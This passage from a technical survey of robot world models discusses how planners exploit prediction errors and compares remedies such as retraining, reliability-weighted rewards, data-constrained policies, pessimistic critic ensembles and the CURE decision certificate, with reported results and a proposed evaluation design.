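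After two rounds of retraining with PLDM, the other world model, the success rate rose from 85.3% to 93.3%, and the adjusted score from 66.6% to 84.8%. With LeWorldModel, false grasps became much rarer, but the planner could still exploit errors in the model. Retraining collects data where the planner's choices go wrong, which is where corrections are most useful. But each round requires more real failures. A robot that misses a cube loses a few seconds, but it may collide with something if the model wrongly predicts that a path is safe.

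### Discounting unreliable predictions

Another way to deal with imagined successes is to reduce their influence on training. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate how unreliable each short clip of imagined video is. The network learns to predict a score that combines image quality with differences in appearance, depth and motion between generated clips and real recordings of the same actions. Once trained, it can make this estimate without a real recording.

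The score H, between 0 and 1, lowers the reward for an imagined clip:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.8, a reward of 1 becomes 0.76. With α = 1, it becomes 0.2.

On 50 clips that people had labelled, the network gave a randomly chosen unreliable clip a higher score than a randomly chosen reliable one 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. Many clips looked good but showed events that did not match the recordings.

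Training in the world model with the reliability score raised a robot policy's average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7% on three sets of simulated tasks. The same training without the score reached 60.9%, so most of the gain came from the training. The score helped most on tasks that test spatial relations, where it raised success from 69.2% to 77.2%. On the Goal set, it lowered success from 64.0% to 61.6% with α = 0.3, while α = 1 gave 66.2%. On two real-robot tasks, success rose from 27 of 40 attempts (67.5%) to 32 of 40 (80%), but this increase could be due to chance.

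This formula would not suit pain signals, because it would change a penalty of −20 in an unreliable clip to −15.2, making the imagined collision seem less harmful. A designer would have to leave negative rewards unchanged or subtract a separate amount for unreliability.

### Staying near the data

The planner can avoid many errors by choosing actions like those in its training data. *TD-M(PC)²* does this indirectly, by training the policy network to prefer actions that the planner has already taken. The critic's targets then involve more familiar actions. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average final score on the humanoid tasks, but raised the average only slightly on seven other tasks.

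BMPC trains the policy network to imitate the planner. This makes the critic's values more relevant to what the robot will do, but the planner keeps changing as the critic and model learn, so old examples go out of date. Planning again for every training example would be very slow, so BMPC refreshes only 0.8% of the examples, whereas similar methods refresh at least 99%.

Chang and colleagues argue that imitation is an unstable remedy because the planner's choices change much faster than the policy network's. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) raises the concern that BMPC's refreshed examples may contain actions on which the model has not been trained. *EfficientTDMPC* therefore adds an optional penalty for uncertain predictions when it replans old examples.

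Another option is to keep imagined data out of training. In *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), the critic and policy learn only from real experience, and the agent uses the world model only to search when choosing an action. Model errors can still affect a decision, but they do not build up in the critic. The search makes each decision slower.

Jia and colleagues tested an extreme form of staying near the data. For each task, they found the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end positions best matched the robot's current position and goal. The robot then executed the average of those sequences, without using a world model, and solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When it instead used a world model to choose one of the same 30 sequences, it solved 84 or 87, depending on the model.

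Averaging the recorded routes worked badly where the route had to be precise. In a task with a wall and a single door, it solved 3 of 64 cases, while a search that started from the recordings solved 59. The recorded routes went through the door at different times, so their average often missed it. Averaging also needs many suitable demonstrations and the final position of the robot's hand. Without that position, it solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks.

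*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes a failure to the planner if another planner could have avoided it with the same model and the same amount of search. By this standard, choosing an action whose value the model overestimates can also be a planning error, because a planner that stays near familiar actions may avoid it without a better model.

### Ensembles and pessimism

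Chang and colleagues reduce overestimation by training ten critics and using the lowest of their predictions, both in the training targets and in the planner's scores. An action therefore scores well only if all ten critics give it a high value.

In the selection calculation, a single critic choosing among 1,000 equally good actions overrates the chosen one by 3.24σ on average. Using the lowest of ten independent predictions for each action reduces this to about 0.06σ. With only ten actions, the same rule underrates the chosen one by about 0.7σ. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how many actions the planner compares.

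Real critics are less independent because they learn from the same recordings. If a harmful action appears in none of the recordings, all ten critics may overrate it, in which case even their lowest prediction will be too high.

The method improved planning in Chang and colleagues' tests. On five standard movement tasks, adding a planner to MR.Q lowered its average score from 1.46 to 0.67, but with ten critics and a few smaller changes, the planning agent scored 1.54. On humanoid tasks with hands, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.44 for TD-M(PC)², 0.38 for BMPC and 0.22 for TD-MPC2. On a third group of tasks, it scored 0.81, slightly below BMPC's 0.86.

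Using two critics instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on the five standard tasks and by 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands. Using twenty was little better than using ten. The additional critics require more computation, although the total is similar to TD-MPC2's.

A planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between critics. In the running-dog task, *Dream-MPC* found that runs with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. Disagreement was less closely related to the critics' errors, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.68. The penalty slightly improved BMPC in two of three groups of tasks but made TD-MPC2 worse in all three. A planner that penalises uncertainty also rejects unfamiliar actions that are good.

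### A certificate for decisions

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, estimate whether the training data justify trusting a planner's choice. Their method, CURE, starts from a bound on regret, which is how much worse the planner's choices are than the best available ones:

regret ≤ ε‖α* − α‖ + E[û(a*) − û(planner)]

Here ε is the model's typical error when it compares actions, and û is a predicted value. For each action, α is the planner's probability of choosing it divided by how often the training data contain it in the same situation. α* is the same ratio for a planner that always chooses the best action, a*. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the root mean square over the training data. If the planner always picks the highest prediction, the last term is zero or negative.

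The same model error can lead to much more regret when the planner chooses an action that is rare in the training data. Suppose there are two actions and the model error is 0.05. The planner chooses the worse action, which makes up a fraction p of the training data. Then ‖α* − α‖ = 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), and the regret is at most 0.05 times this value. That limit is 0.10 if p is 0.5, 0.23 if p is 0.05, and 0.71 if p is 0.005.

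Nobody knows the best action in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action b:

certificate = (predicted advantage over b) − ε‖α_b − α‖

CURE relies on the planner if this number is above −τ for every action b, where τ is a small tolerance that the designers choose. In the example, a predicted advantage of 0.3 is enough when p is 0.05, but not when p is 0.005.

In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks on a table, Kim and colleagues measured regret on a scale where the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. The 22% of decisions that were trusted had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

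Higher video quality did not mean better decisions. The 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of image accuracy had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. The standard model also produced more realistic videos than the models CURE selected, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

If the certificate fails, CURE can collect new recordings of actions that the data lack. In the block-pushing task, when the original data rarely contained the needed actions, 300 such recordings lowered regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding 300 recordings of the robot's usual behaviour instead lowered it only to 0.38. CURE can also give rare examples more weight in training or, when the data are adequate, average more imagined rollouts.

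Searching more widely helped only when the data covered the actions. When 5% of the recordings departed from the robot's usual action, increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 128 lowered the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

Across four tasks, CURE also had lower average regret than pessimistic rules that used the same data. The best of these rules used ten world models and had a regret of 0.236 at the 5% level, compared with 0.178 for CURE.

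To issue a certificate, CURE must estimate how often the training data contain each action, which is harder for long sequences of movements than for a short list of pushes. It also estimates the model's error from held-out recordings, and that estimate can be wrong. In tests on real video, nobody could observe the results of actions the robot had not taken, so another model had to estimate them. A robot also needs a safe fallback for when the certificate fails, which happened for 78% of the block-pushing decisions.

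### Comparing the remedies as search grows

| Remedy | How it reduces errors | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying near the data | Avoids actions the model knows little about | May miss better actions | The data lack a good action |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Lowers values when critics disagree | Several critics or models | All of them make the same mistake |
| Reliability score | Reduces the reward for doubtful predictions | Recordings to train the scorer | The scorer misses the error |
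| Retraining on failures | Corrects errors the planner has exploited | More real failures | The new planner finds other errors |
| Certificate | Identifies decisions the data support | Estimates of error and coverage, and a fallback | Those estimates are wrong |

Most of these studies test a remedy at only one search size, so they don't show which remedies would still work with a much larger search. To find out, researchers could give each method the same recordings and draw 10,000 candidate plans for each situation in a simulator. The planner would choose from the first 10 plans, then the first 100, the first 1,000 and all 10,000. Running each chosen plan from the same starting state would show whether actual return rises along with predicted return as the search grows.

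They would then repeat the test with a search that concentrates on high-scoring plans, since it may find errors that random candidates miss. Replacing the predicted final states with the real ones would separate the critic's errors from those of the dynamics network. Some situations should include rare collisions, and the results should list collisions separately from regret, because a small average loss can hide a serious harm. The methods would also need equal computing time and equal numbers of real runs. Otherwise, an ensemble might do better because it used more computation, or retraining might do better because it used more data.

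Pessimistic ensembles should work only as long as their members make different mistakes. Staying near the training data should keep predictions reliable, but a larger search would soon stop finding better plans. The share of decisions that certificates approve should fall as the search moves into unfamiliar actions. If that share stays the same while actual returns fall, the certificates' estimates of error or coverage are wrong. Retraining should be tested over several rounds, with a new search after each, because even when the model no longer predicts false grasps, the planner may find other actions whose value it overestimates.
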